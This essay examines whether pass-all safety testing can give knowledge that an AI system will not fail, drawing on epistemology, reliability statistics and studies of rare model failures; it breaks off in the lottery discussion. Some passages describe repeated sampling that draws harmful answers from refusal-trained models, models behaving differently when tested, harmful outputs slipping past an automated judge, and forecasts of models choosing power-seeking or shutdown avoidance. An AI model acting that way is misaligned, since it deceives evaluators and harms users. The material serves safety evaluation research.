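# Whether High-Probability Safety Evidence Can Give Knowledge That an AI System Will Not Fail

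## The question and the ideas it needs

Developers test an AI system before they release it, usually by giving it many queries and counting how often it does something they have defined as a failure. If the system passes every test, that record can make it very probable that the system will not fail on a later query, or even over many later queries. Whether anyone can thereby *know* that it will not fail is a separate question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief. Epistemologists have long argued over a similar question, whether someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery knows that the ticket will lose. Some of them also hold that people ought to assert only what they know. If they are right, a developer with a clean test record may say "it will not fail" only if the developer knows this, and otherwise may say only "it will very probably not fail".

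### An assistant with a clean record

Take an ordinary chatbot assistant that has answered 3 million test queries without one serious failure. The developers fixed in advance what counts as serious: say, advice that would lead a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. Suppose also that the people who checked the answers missed nothing, and that real users send the same mix of queries as the testers did. (Both assumptions are generous.) On the strength of this record somebody might form any of four beliefs:

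- The assistant will not seriously fail on the next query.
- It will not seriously fail in one user's year, which comes to 1,000 queries.
- It will not seriously fail in one firm's use of it, which comes to 100,000 queries.
- It will not seriously fail anywhere in one day of the whole deployment, which comes to 1 billion queries.

Each of these is a *no-failure belief*, meaning a belief that a specified failure will not occur on one query or over a stated number of queries. The belief about the next query is true if one answer is right, while the belief about the whole day is true only if all billion answers are right.

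The same record also supports a different kind of claim, that the assistant seriously fails on fewer than one query in a million. Three million clean tests support this at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It is a *rate claim*, a claim that the *per-query failure rate* is below a stated number. That rate is the chance that one query from this mix produces the failure.

The rate claim allows some failures, so it can be true while a no-failure belief is false, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant's real rate is one serious failure in 2 million queries, which makes the rate claim comfortably true. A billion queries at that rate still produce about 500 serious failures, so the belief about the whole day is almost certainly false. The narrower beliefs can also be false. Each failure happens to a particular user on a particular query, and anyone who believed a moment earlier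 that this query would go well was wrong.

A no-failure belief can also be true when the rate claim is false. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 queries fails too often for the rate claim to be true, but it will very probably handle the next query properly, which would make the belief about that query true. So even if a tester's evidence is good enough for her to know the rate claim, it remains an open question whether she knows any of the four no-failure beliefs.

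### Truth, belief and justification

Most epistemologists hold that a person can know something only if it is true. Philosophers call this feature of knowledge *factivity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election. Hillary Clinton did not win, so nobody knew that she would, however sure many people were. Allan Hazlett has argued that the verb "know" does not always require truth, since people say things like "I knew she was going to win" about a candidate who lost, but most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration.

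Factivity means that if the assistant gives a dangerous answer at four in the afternoon, nobody knew that morning that the day would pass without one, however much testing had been done. This holds even if nobody notices the answer, because the answer still makes the belief false. When no failure occurs, it is harder to say whether someone who believed that none would occur knew it.

Whether high-probability evidence can give knowledge depends on what knowledge requires besides truth. One requirement is outright belief, which is more than assigning a high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as closer to a commitment or to being sure. A tester may put the probability of a good answer to the next query above 99.9999 percent without believing outright that the answer will be good. Highly probable claims are also sometimes false.

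Knowledge also seems to need justification. Someone who tosses a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails does not know this even if it does land tails. Philosophers disagree about whether a justified belief must fit the believer's evidence or must come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A justified belief can be false on either view. For example, the unlucky user who receives the dangerous answer may have been justified in expecting a good one. Philosophers also disagree about whether a high probability alone can justify *outright* belief, and the lottery ticket is the standard case in that debate.

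A belief can be true and justified and still not be knowledge. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, gives the example of a stopped clock. Suppose a clock stopped at midnight, and someone who doesn't know it is broken looks at it at noon and concludes that it is noon. Her belief is true, and she has the same reasons for it as anyone who reads the time from a clock. But she doesn't know that it is noon, because she just happened to look when the hands were right, and would have formed a false belief if she had looked five minutes earlier.

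Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963, and few epistemologists now think that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge. Suppose that all 3 million of the assistant's test queries went to last month's model by mistake, and that the current model, which nobody has tested, happens to get through the day without a failure. The tester's belief that it would do so was true, and she had good reasons for it, but the tests had no connection with the model her belief was about. In the running example, the tester did test the right system, so if she lacks knowledge there, it must be for some other reason.

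### What fallibilists allow

Tests never prove anything about a system's next answer, since three million good answers are logically compatible with a bad answer to the next query. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fallibilism traces the general point to David Hume: even if every observed case of some kind has had a certain feature, it does not follow that any unobserved case has it, however many have been observed. A quick answer to the whole question would be that nobody therefore ever knows that an AI system will not fail.

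The conclusion follows only if knowledge requires evidence that guarantees the truth of what one believes. That requirement would rule out knowledge of the rate claim as well as the four no-failure beliefs, since a run of 3 million clean tests is compatible with a high failure rate and extraordinary luck. It would also rule out much everyday knowledge. Leite points out in *Fallibilism* that people ordinarily know who the President is, although their evidence does not guarantee that the President hasn't died in the past five minutes.

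*Fallibilists* reject the requirement. They hold that a person can sometimes know something even though she could have had exactly the same justification for believing it if it had been false. This view is widely accepted, though Leite notes significant dissent. If it is right, the lack of a guarantee does not by itself rule out knowing that the assistant will not fail. But fallibilists still have to say which evidence gives knowledge without a guarantee, and Leite regards the status of merely statistical grounds, as in a lottery, as arguably the most important problem they have left to solve.

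Fallibilists think a person can know something even when their justification is compatible with the belief's being false, but they do not think anyone can know a falsehood. Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that developers who present a *safety case* for an AI system (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) are making a fallible knowledge claim, and that such claims can turn out to be false. Given factivity, this is best read as saying that the developers can turn out to have had a justified belief but not the knowledge they claimed. "Acceptably safe" is also much closer to the rate claim than to a no-failure belief, since a system can meet a standard of acceptable risk and still fail now and then.

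### Two kinds of probability

The phrase "the probability of a failure" is ambiguous. *Objective chance* is the probability an outcome has in the world at a given time, regardless of anyone's evidence. For example, a radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and would have that chance even if nobody had ever studied radium. *Epistemic probability* is how probable a claim is on someone's evidence. For example, in light of the geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), which distinguishes both kinds of probability from a person's own degree of confidence, which can be much higher than the evidence supports.

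Objective chance and epistemic probability can differ widely, as when a coin has landed but is still hidden under someone's hand. The objective chance that it landed heads is now either 1 or 0, because it has already landed, but the epistemic probability for the people in the room is still one half.

The assistant could resemble either the atom or the covered coin, and its test record could be exactly the same in both cases. Many assistants choose their words partly by random draws, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a dangerous one the next. There is then something like an objective chance of failure even after the user has typed the query. The draws usually come from a deterministic algorithm, but as Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio remark in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, not every notion of objective chance requires an indeterministic world. If the developers instead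 set the assistant to give one fixed answer to each query, failure is either certain or impossible once the query is in, and the tester doesn't know which. The per-query failure rate then reflects only which queries people happen to send.

The distinction also removes an apparent absurdity in fallibilism. If the tester can know that the next answer will be good on evidence that doesn't guarantee it, she should seemingly be able to say "I know it will be good, but it might not be", which sounds like a contradiction. Leite replies that it *is* a contradiction, but that fallibilists need not allow it. "Might" here normally means "is possible given what the speaker knows", and if she knows that the answer will be good, what she knows rules out a bad one. She can still consistently say that her evidence falls short of proof. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio similarly point out that even if a person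 can know something that has an objective chance of being false, it doesn't follow that she can know it while it has an *epistemic* chance of being false.

### Possible worlds and close worlds

The stopped clock example suggested that knowledge is connected to how easily one could have been wrong. Philosophers usually explain this using possible worlds. A *possible world* is a complete way things could have gone. In one possible world, a dropped marble passes straight through the floor without damaging it, which quantum mechanics gives a tiny but nonzero chance of happening. A *close world* is a way things could easily have gone, such as the world in which the woman looked at the stopped clock five minutes earlier.

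Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, who use the marble example, show that there are problems with defining a world as close whenever it still has some chance of coming about. They call a world *branching* if it has the same laws of nature as the actual world and the same history up to a given moment. If every branching world were close, a world in which the marble tunnels would be close to anyone who has just dropped one, and it is at least odd to say that a marble could easily tunnel. If *only* branching worlds were close, no true belief about the present or past could easily have been false, because every branching world agrees with the actual one about the present and the past. But the woman's belief that it was noon could very easily have been false.

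Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, describes freedom from this sort of error as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it depends on which worlds are close, not on how probable they are. Nobody has an exact rule for which worlds are close. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, closeness depends on the person, the belief, the time and how the person formed the belief, but is still vague. Suppose that an assistant answers the next query well but would have given a dangerous answer if one word had been different. Philosophers who agree on every fact about the assistant can still disagree about whether the user could easily have typed the other word, and so about whether the world where that happens is close.

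### Two requirements, and two senses of "safety"

Much of the dispute over beliefs that a system will not fail is between reliabilists and defenders of the *safety condition*. Reliabilists judge a belief, such as the tester's, by how often the process that formed it produces true beliefs. Defenders of the safety condition, chiefly Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, hold that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely.

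The name "safety condition" can be confusing here because engineers use "safe" in a different sense. Kaas and Habli explain that engineers call a system safe when it is free from harm or, since that is rarely possible in a complex system, when the risk of harm is acceptably low. The safety condition applies to beliefs and has nothing to do with harm. Someone who watches a chainsaw cut through a log and concludes that it could take off a hand has a belief that could not easily have been false, so the belief meets the condition even though the chainsaw is dangerous. The stopped clock is harmless, but the belief that the woman formed by looking at it fails the condition.

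## Failure rates per query and over a whole deployment

Three million clean tests support the claim that the assistant fails on fewer than one query in a million, and the calculation behind this is short. Suppose that the assistant fails on each query with probability p, and that the result of one query has no bearing on the result of another. It then handles one query properly with probability 1 − p, two queries with probability (1 − p)², and n queries in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a freak result. By the usual convention, a tester rejects any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5 percent likely, so the largest value she can't reject is the solution of

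(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3 million, the bound is one in a million. A tester who wants 99 percent confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01, which gives about 4.6/n, and needs about 4.6 million tests without a failure to claim the same bound.

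The method also works if some tests end in failure. The tester finds the largest p at which she would still have had a 5 percent chance of seeing as few failures as she did. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and *COIN* (2025) uses it to cap the error rate of language models that answer only some of the questions they receive. One failure in 3 million tests raises the bound from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million, so a single failure weakens a rate claim only a little.

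### What 95 percent confidence means

"95 percent confidence" means that if the tester always sets her bounds this way, at most 5 percent of them will lie below the true rate. This is different from a 95 percent probability that p is below one in a million. The calculation assumes a value of p and gives how often the tests would then come out clean, without accounting for how probable each value of p was before the tests.

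Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, each with a true failure rate of one in 500,000 queries. Each system has about a 0.25 percent chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure, so two or three will pass, and the rate claim is false of all of them. Another laboratory tests 1,000 systems that each fail once in 10 million queries. About 740 of those will pass, and the rate claim is true of them all. Testers at both laboratories report 95 percent confidence. A tester who knows only that her own system passed can't tell which laboratory she works in.

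Developers who patch a system after a failure and test it again can also overestimate its safety. If 20 successive versions each fail on average once in a million queries, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of them gets through 3 million tests without a failure. A developer who reports only the successful run has much weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

The rule also requires the tester to fix the number of tests in advance, but developers who watch results as they arrive often don't. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever she decides to stop. It covers only kinds of failure that testing has not yet found, on the grounds that developers can often fix the kinds they have already found, or at least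 plan for them. The idea comes from a 1953 estimate of the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If three kinds of serious failure had each appeared once in the assistant's 3 million tests, the estimated chance that the next query brings a new kind would be one in a million. In Li and colleagues' trial on records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than a simple bound that corrects the 1953 estimate for repeated checks. It still supports only a claim about the rate of new kinds of failure, not the belief that none will appear.

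### From one query to a billion

The *aggregate failure rate* is the chance of at least one failure over N queries. Since all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N, at least one goes badly with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derive the same formula for software that receives a steady stream of inputs. They approximate it as 1 − e^(−Np) for small p and large N.

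If p is one in a million, the highest rate that the clean tests do not rule out, the aggregate failure rate is about 0.1 percent for one user's year of 1,000 queries and about 9.5 percent for the firm's 100,000 queries. At the same rate, the expected number of failures in the day of 1 billion queries is 1,000, and the chance of having none is e^(−1000), which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. That daily volume is realistic, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the use of language models at billions of queries a day.

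The expected number of failures, Np, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when Np is small. Angell and colleagues consider a system with a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, and their approximation gives a probability of 1. That 1 is the expected number of failures per day. The chance of at least one failure in a day is about 63 percent, because some days have more than one failure and others have none.

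Together, the two formulas give the number of tests needed for a given level of confidence. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of any failure over N queries is below 5 percent, a tester must show that p is below about 0.051/N, which takes about 58 × N tests without a failure. For the user's year that is 58,000 tests, so the assistant's record is far more than enough. For the firm it is 5.8 million, nearly twice what the developers ran, and for one day of the whole deployment it is 58 billion.

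### Predicting from the record

A tester might prefer to ask how probable a failure is given the tests, without picking out one value of p. To do that she needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes how probable she took each value of p to be before testing. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, on which every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The probability of N more successes after n successes is then the average of (1 − p)^(n+N) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. The averages are 1/(n + N + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the probability that the next N queries all go well is

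(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

| Queries | Chance of a failure if p is one in a million | Chance of a failure on a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one user's year) | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 (one firm) | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 1 billion (one day of the deployment) | practically 100% | 99.7% |

For the user and the firm, the uniform prior gives about a third of the figure in the first column. This is because the first column uses the highest failure rate that the tests do not rule out, while the average value of p after 3 million clean tests is about one in 3 million.

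This lower average can't be the explanation for the whole day. A system that failed once in 3 million queries would produce about 333 failures in a billion, and its chance of a clean day would be negligible. Yet the uniform prior gives a clean day a probability of 0.3 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that p is three in a billion or lower, since 3 million tests can't distinguish such a system from one that fails once in 3 million queries. A tester who is uncertain about p should therefore give a long clean run more probability than if she knew that p equaled its average. Because of this uncertainty, seeing one failure should also lead her to roughly double her estimate of the chance that the next query fails, even though the first failure has no influence on the next query.

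The prediction for the whole day depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second tester starts with a 10 percent probability that the assistant is unable to fail at all, and spreads the other 90 percent uniformly over the possible failure rates. After 3 million clean tests, she should put the chance of a failure in the next billion queries at about 3 in a million. The first tester has the same record and his arithmetic is also correct, yet he is nearly sure that the day will bring a failure. Part of the reason for the second tester's confidence is that a uniform distribution puts almost all its weight on rates that 3 million tests would easily have exposed, so a clean record quickly makes "it cannot fail" the only likely explanation. Still, the record can't settle the matter alone. Someone who wants to be confident of a clean day needs a reason, from outside the tests, to think that the system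 might be unable to fail.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that the computers in a passenger aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of this kind had prompted the 1993 paper. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because of the aggregate failure rate. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

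Littlewood and Strigini showed that if software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor has no other information, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is the uniform-prior formula again, with hours in place of queries. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a clean record gives even odds of another clean run of the same length. The engineers would have to observe a billion hours without failure to get even odds of a billion more. For the assistant, 3 million clean tests give even odds that the next 3 million queries will also be free of failures, and the full deployment handles that many in a little over four minutes.

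Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made the same point in calendar time. They calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure is also far too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

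Repairing faults as testing reveals them makes a system more reliable, but each further improvement tends to take more testing. Littlewood and Strigini report that when engineers tested a command and control system this way, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. They suggest that faults which cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones until last. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair record of an experimental program whose first six versions went from failing on 98 percent of inputs to failing on fewer than one in a thousand. They projected that reaching the reliability aircraft need would mean removing about 17 faults, and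 that finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use.

A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers can be confident in a repair only after the software has run for a long time without a failure. For an AI developer, this suggests that tests of last month's model are weak evidence about the retrained model, unless there is reason to think that retraining did not change its behaviour on the tested queries.

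Aircraft are certified and have an excellent safety record, so engineers evidently rely on more than tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers also rely on a detailed understanding of the design. Suppose this understanding makes them 95 percent confident, before testing, that the system contains no relevant fault. On a deliberately cautious calculation, n failure-free hours then make another 10n likely. Without the prior confidence, n failure-free hours would give only even odds of another n. On that basis, engineers can put a few systems into service for a year and use that year's experience as evidence for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to AI systems, because developers train them on examples and can't explain in detail why they behave as they do.

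Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of AI systems can run an enormous number of tests quickly, and even 58 billion is physically possible. But those tests would cover only a single day of deployment while using as much computing as 58 days of it, and someone would have to check 58 billion answers.

### Unequal risks and failures that come together

The calculations so far use a single p, although some queries are riskier than others. Let q be the chance that a particular query gets a bad answer on one attempt. If q were known for every query, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 minus the product of all the (1 − q) terms. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines aggregate risk this way. The per-query failure rate p is the average of q over the whole mix of queries. As long as each query is drawn independently from that mix, the earlier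 formula still holds when the risks are unequal, because only the average matters.

They do matter to anyone whose queries are unlike the mix. Suppose that one query in a thousand is about doses of medicine, and that all the assistant's serious failures happen on those queries. The 3 million tests then included only about 3,000 queries that could have gone wrong, and 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate for dose queries. A nurse who asks the assistant 1,000 questions about doses in a year could face a 63 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer, even though the same test record limits an ordinary user's chance to 0.1 percent. The tester's rate claim is still true in this case, but it is an average over the whole mix and doesn't tell the nurse her own risk.

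*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example from automatic trains. The railway requires its system for detecting people on the track to miss at most one person in 100 million. The system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system meets the requirement while missing dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate.

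One remedy is to estimate a separate rate for each kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for components such as the object detectors in cars, where a single rate can hide a camera's worse performance in heavy rain. They divide the conditions by weather, lighting and so on, and track how much evidence there is for each combination. But each kind of situation then gets only some of the tests. If a developer divides 3 million tests equally among 1,000 kinds of situation, she has 3,000 for each, and the rule of three gives her a bound of one in 1,000 for each.

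Failures may also be correlated. Suppose the firm uses the same standard wording for all 100,000 queries, and that this wording either causes no failures or makes every query fail. If the chance that it makes them all fail is one in a million, the firm's aggregate failure rate is also one in a million, far below the 9.5 percent for independent queries. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, because the rarer event would produce 100,000 failures at once.

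When failures cluster, the expected number remains Np, but the chance of at least one can be anywhere between p and Np (or between p and 1, if Np is greater than 1). This upper limit supports the no-failure beliefs that cover fewer queries. If p is one in a million for the user's queries, her chance of a failure is at most 0.1 percent, whether or not the failures are independent. For the day of a billion queries, Np is 1,000, which sets no useful limit on a probability. An average of a thousand failures a day might mean roughly a thousand every day, or a million on one day in a thousand and none on the rest.

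Clustering does more harm in testing. If the 3 million test queries are 3,000 questions, each in 1,000 versions that always succeed or fail together, the developers have in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 again.

The same problem affects backup systems. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that run once a second and vote on the result. Each program fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance of a system failure could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. In experiments, separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that this would happen even if the programmers had never communicated, because some inputs are harder than others.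 A developer who adds a second AI model to check the first can't just multiply the two failure rates, since both models may well fail on the same query.

### Users who try again

Someone who wants a harmful answer can choose a risky query, rather than one from the ordinary mix, and send it repeatedly. If each attempt has probability q of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is one in 1,000, that chance is 63 percent over 1,000 attempts.

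Angell and colleagues measured this effect on five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They sent each model 313 harmful requests in plain form and sampled 10,000 answers to each. An automated judge classified each answer as harmful or not. The researchers also generated one answer per request with randomness turned off, so the model always chose the most likely next word.

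| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These failure rates are for harmful requests, so they can't stand in for the assistant's p on ordinary queries. The right-hand column is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if the model had never given one. Angell and colleagues accept that automated judges make mistakes. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge doesn't raise false alarms that often on every model's answers. Its errors may still explain some of the increase, though it would be surprising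 if they explained all of it.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with a method called importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, this gives the right value of q for the original model. In their tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

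They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 innocent ways, as different users might, and found that the rewording could change q by several orders of magnitude. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to check an estimate as low as 5 in a trillion, so the lowest estimates deserve less trust than the higher ones. But they are enough to check an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000, and Angell and colleagues confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers after fewer ordinary samples. A developer who tests one wording therefore learns rather little about the others.

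### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was good or bad, so it doesn't capture the difference between a query with a q of one in 100 and a query with a q of one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use that difference to forecast failures. They measure q for a small set of queries, then estimate the highest q in a much larger set from the same source.

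To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which increases with q. They then plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach a given score against the score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events like record floods, gives some reason to expect the points for the highest scores to lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, they can see roughly how high q is for the riskiest query in 1,000, and they use the line to forecast q for the riskiest in 100,000.

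They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict behavior across 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these experiments, q was the probability of one specified harmful answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers to the same query. The forecast of the highest q was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because nearly all the probabilities were tiny. The method put the risk too low in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores did so in 72 percent. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a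 system she should have held back.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate failure rate for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. With an error that large, the firm could forecast a risk of 0.5 percent when the true risk was 10 percent. They had more success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would take actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under varying instructions from the company deploying it. Their forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases where no instruction in the test set had made the model favour that option.

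These forecasts extend further than the rule of three because they assume that risk keeps rising along the same line beyond the range of the tests. Littlewood and Strigini said that engineers can't make this kind of assumption about ordinary software, in which a tiny change of input can turn a correct output into a wrong one. A language model's q, however, is continuous, and in the experiments its highest values often followed the line. But the experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a day of 1 billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extrapolate to larger deployments, but they haven't checked this, and an average error of a factor of 20 over the shorter range isn't very encouraging.

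Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates of q. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30 percent of them to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent. Their predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier because the target set was little more than twice the size of the test set and contained other wordings of the same 309 requests.

### When the deployment differs from the tests

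These calculations apply to the mix of queries that the developers tested, and the result can change with the mix even if the system doesn't. Wiesbrock imagines a system that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 percent, and a tester who reverses the proportions will measure 86 percent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7 percent. Both testers could have reached it by weighting their results to match the real proportions.

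That correction requires them to know the real proportions, and for a chatbot these can change after release. Suppose a health service adopts the assistant, and questions about doses rise from one in 1,000 queries to one in 100. If all the serious failures happen on those questions, p rises tenfold, and the expected number of failures in a day of 1 billion queries rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Li and colleagues extend their bound to test queries drawn from a different mix than those in deployment, which helps if the developer can describe how the two mixes differ, but not if people use the assistant in ways nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues don't account for changes in the mix, and they note that hostile users may adapt their queries to the model they are attacking.

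The most difficult case is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. If test queries have a feature that real queries lack, and the model fails less often on queries with that feature, the tests tell developers little about the failure rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Three billion tests without a failure would give a bound of one in a billion on the failure rate during testing, but would be compatible with any failure rate among real users. Angell and colleagues also mention that a sufficiently capable system with bad aims might produce harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise as harmful.

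Developers can reduce the difference by testing on real queries. Herd and colleagues describe running a component in "shadow mode", where it receives the same inputs as the live system but nothing acts on its outputs. An assistant in shadow mode would answer real users' queries while the users saw only the old model's answers, so the queries would contain no sign of a test. This works best for single answers. In a longer conversation, the user's next message would reply to the old model, and an agent carrying out a task with many steps would soon detect that its actions had no effect.

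## Whether an AI failure is like a winning lottery ticket

Even a tester whose queries perfectly match the real ones can only show that a failure is improbable. A lottery win is improbable too, yet most philosophers deny that someone with a single ticket knows it will lose. "This ticket will lose" is the standard example of a *lottery proposition*, a highly probable claim supported only by statistical evidence. If "the assistant will not fail on the next query" is also a lottery proposition, the tester may lack knowledge for the same reason as the ticket holder.

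Philosophers discuss two lottery puzzles, one about what it is rational to accept and one about knowledge. The puzzles need different solutions, and either can arise for an AI system.

### Kyburg's paradox

Henry Kyburg set out the puzzle about rational acceptance in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and suppose that it is rational to accept any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so it is rational to accept of each one that it will lose. Suppose also that anyone who rationally accepts two claims can rationally accept both together. By adding one ticket at a time, a person can then rationally accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But she also accepts that one will win, because she knows the rules of the lottery. Together these claims are a contradiction, which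 it surely isn't rational to accept.

Kyburg's solution was to give up the principle about combining claims. The probabilities give this some support, since the claim that the first nine tickets will all lose has a probability of 0.991, but adding a tenth lowers it to 0.99, which is no longer above the threshold. Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, argues instead that the odds alone never justify believing that a particular ticket has lost, though a person may still believe that it has *very probably* lost.

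A developer can get into similar trouble by believing, for each of a day's billion queries, that the assistant will handle it properly. Together, these beliefs imply that the assistant will handle every query properly, which is almost certainly false if it fails once in 2 million queries. The beliefs don't contradict each other, because nothing guarantees a failure, but holding them is hardly better than holding contradictory ones.

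### Hawthorne's puzzle

John Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) presents a puzzle that involves only one lottery ticket. A man of modest means says he knows that he won't have enough money to go on an African safari this year, and his friends agree. He also has a ticket for a lottery with a large prize. If he won't have enough money for a safari, his ticket won't win. Yet most people would deny that he knows, before the draw, that his ticket won't win.

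These judgments conflict if knowledge extends to what a person deduces from it. In the usual version of this principle, someone who knows one claim and competently deduces a second from it, while still knowing the first, also knows the second. This principle is weaker than the one Kyburg gave up. The second claim is at least as probable as the first, because it is true whenever the first is. So someone can follow Kyburg in refusing to combine claims and still face Hawthorne's puzzle.

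One response is that the man doesn't know he can't afford a safari, but then people would lack much of the knowledge they ordinarily think they have. Someone who parked her car an hour ago thinks she knows where it is, although thieves take a few parked cars every day and she has only statistics to show that hers isn't among them. Another response is that the man *does* know his ticket will lose. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected the principle about deduction. Contextualists hold that the standard for "knowing" something is higher in a conversation about lotteries than in one about holidays. Hawthorne finds problems with every solution, but he is most sympathetic to the view that what a person knows depends partly on which possibilities she is considering and what is at stake for her.

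### Parity reasoning

Hawthorne also suggests why people deny that the ticket holder knows. He calls the line of thought *parity reasoning*, and Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, divides it into four steps. For someone who holds ticket 412 of 1,000, they are:

1. We divide the possibilities into cases in which ticket 1 wins, ticket 2 wins, and so on. Each case is very unlikely, and the holder has about equally good grounds for ruling out each one.
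2. If she can know that ticket 412 will lose, she can know the same of every ticket.
3. It is absurd to suppose that she can know this of every ticket.
4. So she can't know that ticket 412 will lose.

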